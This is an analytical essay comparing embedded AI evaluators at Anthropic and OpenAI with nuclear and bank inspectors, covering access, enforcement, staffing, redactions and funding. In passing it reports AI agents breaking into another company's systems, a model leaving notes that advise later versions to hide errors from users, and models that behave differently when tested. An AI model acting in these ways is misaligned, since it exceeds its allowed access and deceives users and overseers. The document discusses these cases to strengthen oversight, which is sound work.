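Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that the terms break Altman's promise.

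He is right, judging by the published terms. Transluce's six weeks are closer to a visit by an NRC inspection team than to a resident's post. Even Apollo's four months are much shorter than the one to two years that resident inspectors told GAO they needed to feel comfortable at a plant.

### Accord, state laws and bills

On September 29 President Trump met AI executives at the White House and presented an accord signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and signaled that the government would not regulate for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

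California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced AI that mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. California's law is in force and carries penalties. The state also sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records, but only after something has gone wrong.

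OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different federal regimes. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed tests modeled on aircraft certification, after which the government could block or reverse a release. A draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the draft would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it very hard for the executive branch to stop a model. Mowshowitz thinks the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was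 not clearly better than passing nothing.

The proposal closest to the NRC's program comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would continuously check whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks meet federal minimum standards. The program would cover every company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Senior officials could order a halt to dangerous work, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The program would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

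### How bank supervisors work

In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The teams read daily, weekly and quarterly reports, meet people from the board down to individual business lines, and study a few subjects in depth. They mainly check how a bank identifies and controls its risks, which remain the bank's responsibility. The NRC divides responsibility with plant operators in much the same way.

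The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, tends to keep examiners permanently in banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. Both can supervise closely because most of the evidence is in records. Being on site matters less than the right to see any record, sustained attention from people who know the particular company, and the discretion to follow up whatever looks wrong. Peter Wills's 2025 paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for this kind of supervision of AI companies, including powers to prohibit, delay, modify or undo a model's release.

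Evidence about AI is also mostly in computer systems, in the form of training logs, test results and alerts from software that monitors models. An evaluator can read a training log from anywhere, whereas an NRC inspector working from home in 2020 could not see a rusty pipe. Work on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, is an exception because a company has good reason to keep them on its own premises.

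The other exception is conversation. At Peach Bottom in 2007, the guards' warning reached the NRC through the resident inspectors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's list of approved employees would prevent much of this kind of conversation.

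The comparison with banks is weakest on enforcement. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed can only investigate and report, and Hill did not see what they would achieve without such powers. Albert Ziegler, who evaluates models at the security company XBOW, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but thought they could still find risks that a developer had missed and force the developer to make an informed decision before release.

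The Federal Reserve and two other agencies recently narrowed the grounds on which bank examiners can issue warnings or take enforcement action, according to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*. A legal right to inspect therefore does not guarantee that a regulator will use its findings.

### The nuclear model, feature by feature

The table compares the NRC's program with the two kinds of invitation and with ARI's proposal.

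| Feature | NRC at a reactor | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | ARI's proposed examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal regulation gives access equal to an employee's | Agreement gives access similar to an internal risk team's | Agreements limit access to chosen subjects | Law would oblige companies to undergo examination |
| Rules to inspect against | License, federal rules and the plant's own procedures | The company's own safety commitments | Agreed claims, tests or training runs | The company's framework and federal minimum standards |
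| Power to act | The agency can fine a company or shut a plant | Publication | Publication; some can appeal to a board committee | Penalties and emergency orders |
| Specialist support | Regional inspectors and headquarters engineers | METR, with limits on sharing | Four groups with different skills | Federal teams that test models |
| Public reports | Regular, with findings and grades | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with broader restrictions | Yearly summary; company filings stay confidential |

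METR's access comes closest to a resident inspector's, but its findings lack the same enforcement. A resident cannot order a shutdown, but the NRC can, and it closed Peach Bottom one week after receiving the tip about sleeping operators. If METR found an equally serious problem, it could tell Anthropic's managers and later publish a report, and the company would decide whether to stop. The report could influence customers, investors or Congress, but only as fast as they chose to react.

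Licensing AI companies would help even if no license were ever revoked. When the hypothetical feedwater pump fell short of its required flow, nobody had to argue about whether the shortfall mattered, and the license set a deadline for the repair. AI companies write their own limits and can revise them, so an evaluator may find that a company has changed a limit instead of meeting it.

Several expert groups provide specialist support, but the embedded team cannot consult METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects as freely as a resident inspector consults NRC headquarters, because those researchers cannot see the team's work.

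The reporting terms differ most at OpenAI. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the most dangerous behavior may first appear. Its complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody other than the company's executives will see them, but the public will not.

### Ten inspectors for five companies

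Khan counts roughly five American companies at the forefront of AI. If the government gave each of them two resident inspectors, as the NRC does at a typical plant, the program would have about ten posts. An inspector finishing a tour would have about four other companies to move to, whereas an NRC resident can choose from more than 50 sites.

With a five-year limit, about two of the ten inspectors would move each year. If they had to stay in the program, they would often have to swap places, whether or not that suited them or the companies. Each would also arrive at a direct competitor knowing the technical secrets of the company she had just left. A year or two at headquarters between postings would reduce that problem, but the program would need more people to cover the gap.

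Rotation would be easier on inspectors' families than it is at the NRC. Several AI companies have their main offices around San Francisco Bay, so an inspector could change companies without moving.

New inspectors would still have to learn each company. If this took 18 months of a five-year tour, an average of three of the ten would be learning at any time. If tours started at random times, there would be about a 38 percent chance that at least one company had two newcomers at once. Managers could prevent this by staggering the tours, as long as nobody left early.

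Some inspectors would probably leave to work for the companies they inspect, which could offer them far more money. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of the national laboratories. Those powers would help, but matching industry pay would still be difficult. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, says it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times METR's total, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly declined. If two of the ten inspectors took industry jobs in one year, the program would lose a fifth of its staff.

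Two inspectors would also have a great deal to cover. The NRC estimated in 1977 that each resident would spend 1,560 hours a year on site, which comes to 3,120 hours for a pair. If the 80 incidents that California alleges had all happened in one year, spending 40 hours on each would have taken 3,200 hours.

A nuclear plant occupies one fenced site, but an AI company's work is spread over offices in several cities and data centers in many more places. An inspector walking through a data center would see the machines but not which model they were running. Visits could still help confirm that a company's records list all its computing equipment, which matters because a training run could be hidden on unlisted machines.

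In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's placement: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair description of the workload, but the NRC also relies on small samples, which can work if inspectors choose them and can pursue what they find. A team on the scale of the Federal Reserve's would still be much safer, and for five companies it would require 75 to 100 people, fewer than the number of resident inspectors the NRC employs.

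### Why evaluators want to be inside

Evaluators have often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses important risks:

- Companies use their newest models internally long before release, so harm can occur before any outsider has tested them.
- Safety depends partly on the company, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert.
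- Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

Apollo's main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so no amount of testing just before release could have caught it.

OpenAI has also disclosed that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its later versions to hide errors from users. The case shows that important evidence can appear during training, when outside evaluators have seldom been present. It does not prove that OpenAI needed an outsider, because the company found and published the problem itself.

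Embedded evaluators could also address a problem inspectors faced at Peach Bottom, where any operator who saw the door open could wake the others. If a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test, an evaluator could read the records of its ordinary work, much as an inspector might arrive unannounced at 3 a.m. The records may still mislead her, but the model had less reason to change its behavior while producing them.

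The strongest case for the nuclear model is that the possible harm is large, conditions change between scheduled checks, outsiders cannot see the evidence, and far fewer AI companies would need inspectors than the dozens of reactor sites that have had them. Congress and the NRC accepted reasons similar to the first three for posting inspectors at reactors.

### No agreed standard of safety

The NRC can estimate how much a failed pump adds to the chance of core damage, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a flaw in an AI model. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Without a standard, an inspector might miss dangers or hold up harmless work.

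One reply, set out in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to test the company's own claims. Suppose a company claims that its software monitors every internal use of a new model. If an evaluator picks 200 uses at random and finds that 12 (6 percent) had no monitoring, she can show that the claim is false without any theory of what makes an AI system safe. Many NRC findings similarly rest on a company's failure to follow its own procedures.

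However, a company can pass such a test by claiming very little. ARI would have the government, never private evaluators, judge whether each framework is adequate. But the science the government would need to set minimum standards is largely missing, and the companies know the most about it. Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it measures.

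### Trade secrets and redactions

Details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, so a redaction can protect a trade secret and hide a safety problem at the same time. Apollo may publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

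The companies' worries about leaks are reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are attractive targets.

Evaluators have negotiated a right to describe their own limits. Apollo can state which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. This helps readers, who can draw conclusions if they learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. But the right does not settle disputes between the company and the evaluator over redactions. Khan suggests having an official decide such disputes and keeping a complete version of each report on file with a regulator. The regulator could then act on evidence the public cannot see, as the NRC does with security at nuclear plants.

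### Evaluators who need another invitation

Hill argued that if AI companies choose their evaluators, control what the evaluators see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to write a gentler report. In a study by Short and colleagues, factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

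Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace. These measures reduce the financial pressure, but the companies can still decide which evaluators to invite back.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. The NRC can fine a company for dismissing a worker who raises safety concerns, as it did at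 Peach Bottom. Evaluators who work by invitation cannot, though ARI would write whistleblower protection into law.

Government inspectors can lose their independence too, and Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear regulation: rotating inspectors at least every five years, requiring them to wait before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same subject at several companies at once. With only five companies, a team could ask all of them the same question within a few months and see which company or inspector differed from the rest.

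If enough qualified private evaluators emerge, ARI's plan would also have two of them examine each company in each area of risk, one chosen by the company and one by the government. The government would still do some examinations itself. If the company's evaluator regularly found fewer problems than the government's, the regulator would have good evidence of leniency.

### Who would pay

Hill warned that continuous supervision is expensive and can favor large companies that can absorb the cost. If an examiner costs $500,000 a year, including salary and support, a team of 20 would cost $10 million a year per company. That is 10 percent of training costs for a company that just meets ARI's $100 million threshold, but less than 1 percent for one that spends billions. Two inspectors would cost $1 million, or 1 percent at the threshold. The government could scale the team to the company, as the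 NRC does when it assigns more residents to sites with three reactors.

The industry already expects to spend much more than this. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The NRC's fees are one possible model, because plant owners must pay for a resident inspector's time even if they dislike her findings.
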